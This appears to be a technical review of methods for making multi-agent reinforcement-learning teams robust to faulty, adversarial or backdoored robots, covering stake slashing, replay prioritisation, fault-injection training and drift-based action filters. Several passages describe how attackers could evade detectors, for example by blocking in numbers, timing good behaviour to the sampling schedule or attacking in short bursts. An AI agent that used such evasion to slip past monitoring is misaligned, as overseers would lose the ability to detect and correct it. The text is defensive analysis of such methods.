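*BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly reduces a flagged agent's influence on what the team learns. The agents are robots that share one policy and have to reach separate goals on a grid without colliding. Each robot has a token balance that determines how much its experience counts in the next policy update, and flags lower that balance. The balances are stored on a blockchain, a record that several computers copy so that no single one can rewrite it unnoticed.

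At every 32nd step, the detector measures the distance, in grid cells, between a robot's actual position and the position it would have reached by taking the shared policy's most probable feasible move. The detector adds up these measurements over an episode, which lasts at most 256 steps and so provides at most eight. It flags a robot whose total exceeds the team's mean by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

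With a relative threshold like this, blockers can escape detection if enough robots block. Suppose six of eight robots each have a total of 1 and two blockers each have a total of 7. The mean is 2.5, the standard deviation is 2.60 and the threshold is 6.40, so the detector flags both blockers. If a third robot starts blocking and also reaches 7, the mean rises to 3.25 and the threshold to 7.61, and the detector flags none of them. The detector can also flag honest robots. If seven honest robots each have a total of 1 and an eighth has 2, the threshold is 1.62 and the detector flags the eighth for one extra cell.

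Huang and colleagues prove that a detector of this kind can flag at most two robots out of eight at once, and none in a group of three or fewer. If five of the eight are adversaries, it catches at most 40% of them per episode.

At the end of each episode, every robot stakes one token. Flagged robots lose their token, while the others get theirs back with a reward of 0.1 tokens. The designer chooses what fraction of the forfeited tokens to split equally among the unflagged robots, and the rest are destroyed, or "burned". A robot whose balance falls below a minimum is permanently excluded from training.

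For example, eight robots start with 5 tokens each, the detector flags two of them, and the system redistributes both forfeited tokens. The flagged robots drop to 4 tokens and the other six rise to 5.43. A robot's weight in the next update is its share of all the tokens, so a flagged robot's weight falls from 12.5% to 9.9%, and an unflagged robot's rises to 13.4%. If the detector flags the same two robots in each of the next three episodes, they will each have 1 token and a weight of 2.4%, and a fifth flag will exclude them.

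Excluding a robot only removes its experience from training. The robot can still stand in the aisle, and the policy may keep what it already learned from the robot's data.

### The one-round condition

In its simplest form, the incentive condition in *BE-CTDE* is the queue-jumping calculation with tokens. Let *s* be the stake and *b* the amount a robot gains if it isn't flagged. A flag costs the robot both, so deviating in a single round doesn't pay when

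(*p* − *q*)(*s* + *b*) > value of deviating

where *p* and *q* are the chances of a flag for a deviating and an honest robot. If *s* + *b* is 10 and deviating is worth 2, the difference between *p* and *q* must again exceed 20%.

This form assumes that *b* is the same whether or not the robot deviates. That is true if the system burns all forfeited tokens, since *b* is then always 0.1. If the system redistributes them, a robot's behaviour can change the threshold, and therefore its teammates' flags and its own share. Huang and colleagues therefore also give a longer version with separate values of *b* for deviating and not deviating.

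With a stake of 1 and full burning, the condition limits deterrence. If five of eight robots deviate, at least one has at most a 40% chance of being flagged. Its expected loss is at most 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44 tokens, so it will still deviate if deviating gains it half a token. An honest robot gains 0.1 tokens a round if the detector never flags it, but only 0.045 on average if the false positive rate is 5%. If that rate exceeds about 9%, the robot's balance shrinks over time and it drifts towards exclusion.

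The condition applies to a single round and to an agent that wants tokens. Huang and colleagues assume that their attackers want to disrupt the team and don't care about tokens. Against such an attacker, the system relies on exclusion.

### How long exclusion takes

An attacker that keeps deviating will run out of tokens if it loses more on average than it gains. Let *p* now be the lowest chance of a flag that it ever faces, and *b* the most it could gain in a round without a flag. Its average loss per round is then at least

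ε = *ps* − (1 − *p*)*b*

If ε is positive, the expected number of rounds before exclusion is at most

(starting balance − minimum balance + *s*) / ε

The proof compares the attacker's average loss with how far its balance can fall. The balance drops by at least ε per round on average, and the round that excludes the attacker can leave the balance at most *s* below the minimum.

With eight robots and full redistribution, *b* is 0.5, so ε is positive if *p* exceeds one third. An attacker that starts with 5 tokens, needs at least 1 to stay in, and has a 50% chance of being flagged in every round is excluded within 20 rounds on average. If the chance is 40%, the bound rises to 50 rounds. Burning the forfeited tokens stops an unflagged attacker from sharing in what others forfeit, which reduces *b* to 0.1 and the bound at 40% to about 15 rounds.

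Huang and colleagues conclude that perfect detection is unnecessary, which is true under their assumptions. The hardest assumption to meet is that the chance of a flag never falls below *p*, whatever has happened so far. A detector that always catches an attacker in open aisles and never in crowded ones doesn't meet it, even if its average hit rate is 50%. Neither the three identical blockers nor an attacker left in a group of three would have any chance of being flagged.

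An attacker that knew the sampling schedule could also behave perfectly at every 32nd step and act freely at the steps in between. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues more generally that compliance learned under the threat of detection lasts only where detection is likely. Huang and colleagues exclude concealed attacks from their analysis.

The experiments don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions either. The theorem requires a minimum balance at least as large as the stake, so that every remaining robot can pay its next stake, but the researchers set the minimum at a tenth of the stake.

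### The path-finding experiments

Huang and colleagues trained eight robots on a 40-by-40 grid, where three or five of them blocked others, occupied their goals or moved in useless loops. They then tested the learned policy with 8 to 128 robots, without retraining. They started from SCRIMP, an existing path planner with no defence. The Lite version adds the detector but no consequences for flagged robots, and the full system also adds tokens and weights.

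The table shows the results when adversaries were present in testing and obstacles covered 15% of the grid. The first number is the honest robots' collisions with obstacles and walls per 100 robot-steps, not counting collisions with other robots. The second is the percentage of episodes in which every honest robot reached its goal.

| Adversaries | Robots | SCRIMP | Lite | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
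| 37.5% | 8 | 3.12 / 0 | 19.36 / 97 | 17.12 / 100 |
| | 32 | 17.26 / 0 | 21.15 / 94 | 17.13 / 99 |
| | 64 | 18.78 / 0 | 22.68 / 94 | 17.60 / 98 |
| | 128 | 29.45 / 0 | 23.97 / 75 | 20.22 / 81 |
| 62.5% | 8 | 68.55 / 0 | 29.80 / 93 | 25.59 / 99 |
| | 32 | 82.40 / 0 | 32.91 / 94 | 27.68 / 97 |
| | 64 | 92.55 / 0 | 37.10 / 89 | 24.00 / 95 |
| | 128 | 92.79 / 0 | 41.71 / 75 | 35.08 / 77 |

The full system had fewer collisions and more successes than Lite in all 24 conditions, including those with an adversarial majority. It reduced collisions by about 16% on average across the conditions and by at most 35%, from 37.10 to 24.00. Its success rate was at most 7 percentage points higher. With 128 robots, a majority of adversaries and obstacles on 30% of the grid, the full system succeeded in only 38% of episodes and Lite in 34%.

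The biggest improvement in the table, from SCRIMP's success rate of zero to Lite's 75 to 97%, is hard to explain. Lite records flags, but flagged robots still contribute equally to training, so its policy should be about as bad as SCRIMP's. Something other than the consequences of a flag must differ between the two, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate every difference in implementation. Such differences could also account for some of the much smaller gap between Lite and the full system.

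The 24 conditions also reuse the same trained policies, and the researchers have no evidence from independent training runs. One lucky training run could therefore produce an advantage in many conditions.

The 43% figure comes from a different test, in which adversaries took part in training but every robot was honest afterwards. With 32 robots, there were 20.38 collisions when forfeited tokens were burned and 11.59 when they were all redistributed. Huang and colleagues describe the burning version as conventional stake slashing, but it is their own system with redistribution switched off, and it still weights robots by balance, so the comparison measures only the benefit of redistribution. That benefit averaged about 19% across all 24 conditions.

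These results are evidence about reducing a bad agent's weight in training. They don't test deterrence, because the adversaries follow fixed behaviours and would block the aisle whatever the penalty.

### When the rule-breaker is broken

A robot with a slipping wheel also misses the position its policy was steering it toward. If the detector flags it in 90% of rounds and each flag deducts 10 points, the robot loses an average of 9 points a round, but the penalty doesn't fix the wheel. A boycott would be worse, since the healthy agents would give up part of their harvest to pressure a robot that can't change its behavior.

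Reducing the faulty robot's weight could still be useful, because it keeps misleading examples out of the shared policy. For that purpose, the cause of the deviation doesn't matter much. But exclusion in *BE-CTDE* is permanent, so the robot would stay out of training even after a mechanic replaced the wheel. A designer who expects faults would need a way to readmit repaired robots.

Slashing has already punished accidental faults outside the laboratory. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, validators stake money to vote on new blocks of transactions, and they lose part of the stake if they sign contradictory votes. In September 2025, the network slashed 39 validators in one incident. SSV Labs, which develops software for running validators, traced it to a maintenance mistake by the operator, Ankr, which had run a second copy of the validators in parallel. Slashing is rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake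 Consensus Layer* (2023) reports 248 cases up to May 2023, but that count doesn't separate attacks from mistakes.

Penalties may still reduce faults if they fall on someone who can prevent those faults. Ankr can improve its maintenance procedures, and a warehouse operator who loses money whenever a robot misbehaves has a reason to check the robot's wheels. For this to work, the tokens would have to be worth something to the operator.

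### Does the ledger help the team learn?

Learning the policy probably doesn't require a blockchain. The policy update uses only each robot's weight, and keeping the same balances in an ordinary database would produce the same weights and policy. Huang and colleagues didn't test that version. They did test a version with the blockchain but no detector or tokens, and it had far more collisions than the full system when most of the robots in training were adversarial.

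The blockchain could help if several companies shared a fleet and none trusted another to keep the accounts, because each could check that nobody had altered a recorded balance or movement. But the records don't prove that a sensor reading was true or that the learner calculated the update correctly, and the detector and the learning still depend on a coordinator that everybody has to trust.

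## Changing which experience the team learns from

Token balances reduce a flagged robot's weight in each policy update. Drawing its experience from the replay buffer less often has much the same effect, since drawing an entry half as often is equivalent, on average, to halving its weight. Sampling can also treat entries from the same robot differently, so a designer could leave out what robot 3 recorded while its wheel was faulty and keep what it recorded after the repair.

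### Prioritised replay

The simplest algorithms draw every entry in the buffer with equal probability. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead gave each entry *i* a priority *p*ᵢ and drew it with probability

*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σ *p*ₖ^α

The sum runs over all the entries, and α sets how much the priorities matter. In a buffer of five entries with priorities 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the algorithm draws the first entry 4/8 = 50% of the time when α = 1. With α = 0.5, each priority becomes its square root, and the first entry's chance falls to 2/6, or 33%. With α = 0, all five entries have the same 20% chance.

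Schaul and colleagues set the priority to the size of the temporal-difference error, or TD error, plus a small constant that keeps every entry in play. The TD error is the gap between the value an agent expected and the value that the next step implied:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

If a robot valued its position at 3, then received a reward of 5 and reached a position valued at 2, the error with γ = 0.9 is 5 + 1.8 − 3 = 3.8. A large error suggests that the agent can still learn from the entry. This sampling rule improved a standard algorithm's results in 41 of 49 Atari video games. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule as the starting point for training language models.

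A fault also produces large prediction errors, so unmodified prioritised replay will probably sample a broken robot's experience more often than its teammates'. Schaul and colleagues warn that large errors may come from noise, such as random rewards. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) adds that noisy value estimates make learning more variable under prioritised sampling.

One remedy is to set each entry's priority by the rank of its error instead of the size, giving 1 to the largest error, 1/2 to the next, 1/3 to the third and so on. If a fault raised the first entry's error from 4 to 100, its share under the original rule (with α = 1) would rise from 50% to 96%. Under the rank rule it would stay at 44%.

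### Why the correction has to leave a bias

Uneven sampling changes the average from which the agent learns. Prioritised replay can compensate by multiplying each entry's update by an importance weight:

*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N* · *P*(*i*)))^β

*N* is the number of entries and β runs from 0 (no compensation) to 1 (full compensation). In the example with α = 1, full compensation gives the first entry a weight of 1/(5 × 0.5) = 0.4 and each of the others 1/(5 × 0.125) = 1.6. The first entry then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average and each of the others contributes 0.125 × 1.6 = 0.2, the same as under equal sampling.

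The same cancellation happens with any priorities, because *P*(*i*) × 1/(*N* · *P*(*i*)) is always 1/*N*. When β is below 1, an entry's average contribution is proportional to *p*ᵢ^(α(1 − β)), so the weights undo part of the emphasis. Full weighting is still useful in ordinary training, because the agent trains on surprising entries often but takes a smaller step each time. Schaul and colleagues argue that this suits neural networks, because large single steps can disrupt them.

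Full weighting defeats the purpose of a correction, however. Suppose each of four robots contributed a quarter of the buffer, and a detector cuts the priority of robot 3's entries from 1 to 0.25. With α = 1, robot 3's share of the draws falls from 25% to about 8%, but full weighting would restore its average influence to 25%. A designer who wants the team to learn less from robot 3 has to keep β below 1 and accept the bias. The usual schedule, which raises β to 1 by the end of training, would gradually switch the correction off. (Deleting the entries is different, since no weight can restore an entry that the algorithm never draws.)

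Biasing which experiences the algorithm draws amounts to assuming how often each event will happen in future. Suppose the buffer holds ten occasions when a teammate handed a load to robot 3. Nine went well and earned 5 points each, and one failed because of the bad wheel and lost 5. The average is 4, so if carrying the load alone earns 3, handing it over is better. If the algorithm draws the failure four times as often as each success, the average falls to (45 − 20)/13 ≈ 1.9 and the team stops handing over. If it drops the failure, the average rises to 5.

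Each of these estimates could be right. Dropping the failure makes sense if a mechanic has permanently fixed the wheel, and drawing it four times as often makes sense if the designer expects about 31% of future handovers to fail.

### Dropping a flagged robot's data or replaying it

A designer deciding what to do with the data should therefore ask whether the fault will recur and whether the data is accurate. A robot with a dirty camera stores observations that don't match its surroundings. A robot with a jammed motor may store the command "drive" followed by no movement, and healthy robots that share its policy would learn that the command doesn't move them. In both cases it is best to drop the faulty robot's own entries. The exception is a lasting fault that the robot can sense. For example, if a robot can sense that one of its motors is dead, its entries are worth keeping because it needs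 more practice at moving without that motor.

The entries from robots 1, 2 and 4 in the same period, however, accurately record what happens when a robot shares an aisle with a stalled teammate. If stalls are rare but will happen again, drawing those entries more often should help the team learn to cope with them.

A compromised robot's record may well be accurate. Q-learning can use a true record of an action no matter who chose it, so an intruder who drives robot 3 into a shelf adds a valid example of why robots should avoid doing so. But an intruder who expects the team to learn from the data can choose actions to influence what it learns, so dropping the robot's entries is safer.

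Dropping a lazy robot's data would be counterproductive because the robot needs practice. Its few helpful moments are probably scattered among thousands of entries in which it waited, so the algorithm should sample those moments more often. Changing the sampling does little to correct a self-interested robot, because its rewards stay the same however often the algorithm replays them. If the flag was a false positive, dropping the robot's data may discard the first examples of a better strategy.

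Many team algorithms store each time step as one joint entry, with every robot's observation and action and a single shared reward. These algorithms can't sample robot 3's part less often without first splitting the entry.

### Splitting the team's experience

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFER*, worked out how to split it for algorithms like QMIX. There, a mixing network combines the values *Q*ᵢ from the agents' network into the team value *Q*_team. The team's TD error is

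δ_team = *R* + γ*Q*′_team − *Q*_team

where *R* is the shared reward and the prime marks the next step.

Training changes the agents' network to shrink this error. By the chain rule, the change that comes through agent *i* is proportional to *m*ᵢ × δ_team × (slope of *Q*ᵢ). The factor *m*ᵢ is the amount by which the team value rises when *Q*ᵢ rises slightly. If agent *i* were learning alone from a reward *r*ᵢ, the change would be proportional to (*r*ᵢ + γ*Q*ᵢ′ − *Q*ᵢ) × (slope of *Q*ᵢ). Hu and colleagues require the individual changes to add up to the team's change, and making them match agent by agent gives

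*r*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ δ_team − γ*Q*ᵢ′ + *Q*ᵢ

Each joint entry then becomes one entry per agent, with an individual reward. DIFFER samples these entries by TD error, with importance weights. If it used them all equally, the agents would learn exactly as before. DIFFER starts with a small fraction of the entries, because early value estimates are poor, and uses more as training goes on. The mixing network still trains on the joint entries.

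Rearranging the formula shows that an agent's own TD error is *m*ᵢ δ_team. Suppose four robots earn a reward of 5, the team value was 12 and is now 10, and γ is 0.9. The team's error is 5 + 9 − 12 = 2. If the robots' factors are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their errors are 1.8, 1, 1 and 0.2, and with α = 1 the algorithm draws their entries 45%, 25%, 25% and 5% of the time, respectively.

Within a single time step, then, the agents' priorities differ only because the team's value depends more strongly on some agents than on others. Hu and colleagues motivate DIFFER with a StarCraft team of nine fighters and one healer. The healer has a unique job and few examples to learn from. When agents are alike, their errors are similar and DIFFER behaves much like ordinary replay. Hu and colleagues report that DIFFER improved learning on SMAC, a football simulator and simulated robots.

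Hu and colleagues designed DIFFER to select useful experience, not to detect anomalies. It might give high priority to experience from a robot spinning in a busy crossing, because the team's value depends heavily on what happens there. Experience from an idle robot by the wall might get low priority, which would leave that robot with even less of the training it needs. To use DIFFER to correct anomalous agents, a designer would have to multiply each priority by a score from a separate anomaly detector.

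Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics-Assisted Experience Replay Strategy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to algorithms that learn a policy and a value estimate separately. Their method, HAER, splits the reward with the same formula but scores each entry on four quantities:

priority = *w*₁|individual reward| + *w*₂|TD error| + *w*₃|change in the agent's own value| + *w*₄ × entropy + a small constant

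Entropy is high when the agent's policy gives similar probabilities to different actions. During training, a search procedure adjusts the four weights by repeatedly moving two candidate settings towards each other, with some random variation.

Xie and colleagues report an improvement of up to 17.6% in SMACv2, where the agents were alike, and 8% on average in Google Research Football, where they had different abilities. These figures are hard to interpret because the conclusion of the same three-page abstract gives 12.4% and 10.1% over a standard algorithm called MAPPO, and the StarCraft plots show two maps from the original SMAC. HAER doesn't look for anomalies, so a fault that brought a large penalty could raise an entry's score just as a valuable success would.

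Prioritizing experiences by TD error doesn't always help, even with healthy agents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MW-MADDPG*, trained seven simulated drones to attack a defended command post, with five training runs in each of two scenarios. Sampling by TD error didn't significantly improve final reward over random sampling, although rewards were steadier during training. Ranking experiences by a mixture of TD error and immediate reward significantly raised final reward and cut the time to convergence from about 900,000 episodes to 800,000.

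The drone researchers also stopped drawing an entry once the algorithm had used it more than ten times. Compared with replacing the oldest entries, this reduced the variance of the rewards by 27% but made no significant difference to the final reward. A cap like this could be useful after a fault because it stops a few strange entries from dominating training, even if no detector has flagged them.

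### Throwing abnormal data away

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested outright removal with a single agent on six Atari games. They used the PPO algorithm, which learns from each fresh batch of experience without keeping a long-term buffer, so they removed a flagged stretch of play by leaving it out of the next update.

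For each possible action, the detector records the typical output of the policy network's second-to-last layer when the agent chooses that action. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new observation's output to the nearest typical output. If the outputs are normally distributed, the squared distance has a known distribution, which can be used to set a threshold for flagging observations. The algorithm discards a stretch of play if the detector flags half of the observations in it.

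The agent played eight copies of the game in parallel, and the researchers corrupted the observations in four of them with random noise, adversarial changes or images from another game. Removing flagged data reduced the damage. A perfect detector, which knew which observations were corrupt, set the upper limit on what removal could achieve, and a random detector set the lower limit. During training, the full Mahalanobis distance didn't always beat a simpler distance that ignored correlations, perhaps because the policy was changing too fast to estimate them well.

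A detector that trains on the data it accepts can reinforce its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second detector that trains on the rejected data. If the two disagree about an observation, the program classifies it at random. In the game Breakout, the second detector clearly improved accuracy with the ordinary distance measure but made little difference with a version designed to resist outliers.

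The experiment also made detection easier, since the first half of training contained no corrupted data. A team with a robot that was faulty from the start would have no such clean period. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may discard good data and even make the final policy worse. The rule about half of the observations protects against scattered false alarms, but not against the long run of unfamiliar observations that follows when an agent discovers a new part of the game. A teammate's discovery could have the same effect.

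### A coach that breaks agents on purpose

Designers who want a team to cope with faults can cause them in the simulator instead of waiting for them to enter the buffer. In *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) added a "coach", a program that sets the probability that each agent crashes at the start of an episode. A crashed agent stands still or acts at random until the episode ends.

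They first showed why this matters on a small grid, where two agents had 20 steps to touch two buttons. Ordinary QMIX agents each learned to touch the nearer button. When one agent crashed, the other touched its own button and then wandered, because it could not observe that its partner had crashed. An agent trained with crashes went on to touch its partner's button too.

The coach can keep the crash rate fixed, raise it steadily, or adapt it to the team's performance. The adaptive rule is

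new rate = old rate + ρ × (pass − old rate)

where pass is 1 if the team's performance reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ is a small step size. With a crash rate of 5% and ρ = 0.003, a pass raises the rate to 5.285%, while a failure lowers it only to 4.985%. On average, the rate rises whenever the share of passes is larger than the crash rate itself. At a rate of 10%, the coach would keep making training harder unless the team failed about nine checks in ten, so the rule is more demanding than it looks.

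A random draw sometimes crashes far more agents than expected from the crash rate. The coach therefore discards any draw in which the number of crashed agents exceeds the team size times that rate, and draws again. Zhao and colleagues call this re-sampling, but it happens before an episode begins and doesn't change how the algorithm draws from the replay buffer. Unless the researchers rounded the limit up, it would rule out all crashes in a team of eight until the rate reached 12.5%.

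They tested the coach on four SMAC battles in which crashed units acted at random. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Battle | QMIX, 1% crash rate | Coach, 1% | QMIX, 10% crash rate | Fixed 10% in training, 10% | Coach without the limit, 10% | Coach, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 67.0 | 88.6 | 56.9 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 79.2 |
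| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 85.3 | 88.0 | 43.6 | 48.1 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| 8 marines against 5 zealots | 94.1 | 94.2 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| 8 stalkers against 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 88.6 | 93.9 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

The largest gain, in the first battle, is weak evidence of robustness. At a crash rate of 1%, about 97% of battles with three units contain no crash, but the coach's team still won 21.6 percentage points more often. Probably either it had become better at the ordinary battle, or the ordinary QMIX runs, whose win rates varied a lot, did badly by chance. The battle with marines gives clearer evidence. The two teams were equal at a crash rate of 1%, and the coach's team was 9.5 points ahead at 10%. In the last battle, the gain at 10% was only 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 12.2 between the coach's runs.

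Training with a fixed crash rate of 10% also gave most of the benefit, without any adaptation. When the researchers tested both methods at 10%, the win rates differed from the full coach's by 1.3 to 4.4 points. Without the limit on crashed agents, the adaptive coach did worse than the fixed rate in three of the four battles. The adaptive coach was also sensitive to its settings. In the first battle, reducing ρ from 0.003 to 0.001 lowered its win rate at 10% from 79.2% to 65.0%, below the fixed rate's 74.8%. A designer who already knows roughly how often agents will crash may prefer the simpler fixed rate.

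Training for crashes can lower the win rate when crashes are rare. At a 1% crash rate, the marines won 94.1% of battles after ordinary training, but only 86.9% to 90.0% after training with a fixed crash rate.

### Choosing the worst moment for a fault

A robot that stalls in a crossing can block the whole team, but one that stalls in an empty corner hardly matters. If robots crash at random during training, much of the training goes to the harmless cases. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARTA, a method that learns when a fault would do the most damage.

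MARTA adds two learning programs to the team during training. At every step, the Switcher either does nothing or picks one agent to malfunction. The Adversary then chooses that agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible, while the others follow their own policies. The team learns to earn as much reward as it can in spite of this. The Switcher tries to minimise

expected sum of γ^*t* × (team reward + *c* if it caused a malfunction at step *t*)

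The cost *c* makes the Switcher selective. If *c* is 2, the Switcher won't cause a fault that would lose the team 0.5 points in an open aisle, but it will cause one that would lose the team 6 points at a crossing. As *c* approaches 0, the Switcher can cause faults everywhere with little penalty, and the team may become so cautious that it does badly when nothing is wrong. In a traffic simulation, the trained Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at the points where cars entered or left.

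Choosing a sensible *c* may be hard, so a second version gives the Switcher a fixed number of malfunctions to use during training. The Switcher observes how many remain and can learn to save them for moments that matter. Mguni and colleagues prove that both versions converge to a solution when the programs store values in a table, and that the first version also converges with linear estimates. They acknowledge that these guarantees don't extend to the deep networks in their experiments.

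Adding MARTA to QMIX raised the final return under injected faults by 11.1% in the traffic simulation, 21.4% in a hunting game and 44.6% in a foraging game. In StarCraft, the gain was 114.9% with three units but only 9.3% with eight. The smaller team has more room for improvement because losing one unit hurts it much more. The researchers label the StarCraft tests SMACv2, although teams of three and eight don't match that benchmark's standard sizes. All the results come from three training runs, and the researchers report the best version of each policy saved during training, which tends to inflate the scores.

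The most informative comparison replaced the Switcher with a random trigger. The team trained with random faults did much worse in the hunting game, so the timing of faults seems to matter, at least in that game. MARTA and EIR, a method designed for teams with adversarial members, performed about equally when the same agent failed in training and testing. MARTA did better than EIR in all four environments when any agent could fail at any step of the test, which is closer to what a real fleet would face.

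### Can a robust team do without a detector?

A team that copes well with a broken member may not need to detect it. A robust policy has no threshold to set and no false positives, and it can respond without first establishing whether a robot is faulty or compromised. It can also respond from the first step of a fault, while a detector is still collecting evidence. Mguni and colleagues say that MARTA needs no extra safety program once the team is deployed, whereas the work of checking every agent's actions grows with the size of the team.

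This works only as far as training covered the failures the team will meet. Pina, De Silva and Artaud, in *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trained six agents with QMIX to cut down trees together. In one version, an agent acted at random for 200,000 of the two million training steps. That team coped better than a normally trained team when one agent failed, and did just as well when none did. But training with two failing agents didn't help when two agents failed, and may have made the team perform worse.

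Pina and colleagues suggest that the double failure confused the agents while they were learning. It also lasted three and a half times as long as the single failure, so the longer disruption could be the cause. They also tried agents that learned independently. Failures disturbed these agents' training much less, but their rewards were far lower throughout.

The coach has been tested on an even narrower range of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues used crash rates of up to 10% and random actions, and they leave other kinds of abnormal behaviour to future work. MARTA trains against more harmful actions, but Mguni and colleagues distinguish the malfunctions they study from adversaries who coordinate to mislead a team. A robot that briefly loses control at a crossing poses a different problem from an intruder who sends plausible false messages for an hour.

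Robust training also doesn't identify which agent has failed. Suppose a healthy team delivers 40 loads an hour. With one broken robot, an ordinary team delivers 24 and a robust team 32. If nobody notices the fault, the robust team loses 80 loads over a ten-hour shift. If a detector raises an alarm and a mechanic fixes the robot in an hour, an ordinary team loses only 16 loads and a robust team 8. The robust team's smaller drop in deliveries could also make the fault harder to notice, and the robot would still be broken when a second one failed.

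If nobody can reach the robot, as with drones in mid-flight, an alarm may not lead to any repair, and a robust policy could provide most of the available benefit. The other drones' policies could still use a flag as an input. The agent on the button grid had to allow for a crash without any evidence of one. It lost nothing by doing so, because the episode would have ended if its partner had touched the other button. In most tasks, though, covering for a teammate that is working properly wastes time.

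## Overriding actions and discounting messages without retraining

The operator of a robot team may be unable to retrain the robots' policies, perhaps because a supplier delivered them as finished files. The operator can still add a program that replaces some of the robots' actions, or one that replaces or weakens some of the messages they receive. Either program can take effect within a few time steps.

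### Measuring drift in an agent's choices

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, built an action filter against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a policy and that a particular trigger sets off. At every step, the filter compares the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions with their usual values:

drift = ½ Σ ((*p*ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here *p*ₖ is the current probability of action *k*, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose that in clean runs, robot 3's probabilities of driving on, waiting and turning back average 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the probabilities are now 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the deviations in units of σₖ are −2, 0 and 4, and the drift is ½(4 + 0 + 16) = 10.

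The formula resembles Kazari and colleagues' Gaussian score, but they compared each action with a prediction for the current situation, while this formula uses a single average over all situations. A healthy robot that turns back at the end of a dead-end aisle, as it should, could therefore get the same drift of 10. The filter also reads the policy's output rather than the robot's movements, so a jammed wheel raises the drift only if it changes what the policy observes.

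In the multi-agent version, the detector calculates drift for each agent separately and then summarises a whole run with up to three numbers:

- Drift magnitude is the average drift.
- Tail occupancy is the share of steps with unusual drift values. The detector estimates how common each value is, as a smoothed histogram would, and counts the steps below a cut-off taken from clean runs.
- The density change rate is the average change, from one step to the next, in how common the drift values are. It is high when an agent keeps switching between ordinary and rare values.

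The detector combines the agents' numbers into team values, converts each value to standard deviations from its clean average, and takes a weighted sum. It flags the run if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The density change rate matters most in competitive games, where a clean agent's drift already varies with its opponent's behaviour. Backdoored agents in these games had unusually uniform drift, which the other two measures can miss. Removing the density change rate lowered the AUC in three competitive games from 0.96–0.98 to 0.80–0.84, and the hit rate at a 1% false positive rate from 88–92% to 45–52%. Yu and colleagues describe all three measures as applying to cooperative teams too, but their algorithm calculates the density change rate only in competitive mode.

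### Waiting for persistent drift

A score for a whole run comes too late to correct an action, so the override uses the drift at each step. It flags a step when the drift exceeds the 95th percentile of clean steps, so it also flags about 5% of clean steps. To avoid reacting to exploration or an opponent's odd move, the override acts only if it has flagged all of the last five steps. It then replaces the agent's action with a stored reference action with probability *p* = 0.5.

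The table shows the trade-off for a window of *k* steps, assuming each normal step has an independent 5% chance of being flagged. The last column assumes the filter flags each step of a real attack with 80% probability.

| Window *k* | Chance that *k* normal steps all get flags | Average steps to the first false trigger | Delay if every attacked step gets a flag | Average delay if 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
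| 1 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 420 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 8,420 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | about 3.4 million | 5 | 10.3 |

The table understates the chance of five false alarms in a row, because false alarms are correlated in practice. For example, a robot that enters a blind aisle stays there for several steps, and its policy's output stays unusual throughout. Suppose that 5% of normal steps still get a flag, but that each flagged step has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The chance of five flags in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%, which is roughly 65,000 times the figure in the table.

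The window also lets short attacks through. An intruder that repeatedly misbehaves for four steps and then behaves normally for one never triggers an override, although it controls 80% of the robot's actions. A CUSUM test could catch this pattern because its running total needn't return to zero after one normal step. *PolicyGuard* (2026) instead checks each step as it happens, using a statistical model of normal behaviour whose uncertainty rises when the agent does something unfamiliar. This could catch a brief attack, but it lacks the window's protection against isolated false alarms.

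In the single-agent tests, Yu and colleagues found that intermediate windows worked best. Replacement probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 clearly helped, and higher ones helped little more.

### Correcting the whole team

In a competitive game, the filter overrides only the victim's actions, since correcting the opponent would be undesirable. In a cooperative team, persistent drift turns on correction for every agent, and the filter then replaces each agent's action with probability *p*. Yu and colleagues correct every agent because one compromised agent can break the team's coordination.

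They don't specify how to combine the agents' flag counts. Each count covers five steps, so it can't exceed five. If the gate opened when the average count reached five, every agent would have to drift at every step, and a single compromised robot couldn't open it. Using the highest count would let one robot open the gate, but it would also make false triggers more common. If each of ten robots had an independent 2% chance of five false flags in a row, the gate would be open about 18% of the time.

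An open gate can itself disrupt coordination. With four robots and *p* = 0.5, all four follow their policies one time in 16, and all four follow the reference equally often. The other 87.5% of the time, some follow their policies while others follow the reference.

### Gains under attack and costs without one

The table shows win percentages over 1,000 rounds. The first three rows cover two-player contests between simulated bodies, and the last two cover cooperative teams trained with QMIX and COMA.

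| Test | No attack | No attack, with filter | Attack | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7 | 51.0 | 18.3 | 47.8 |
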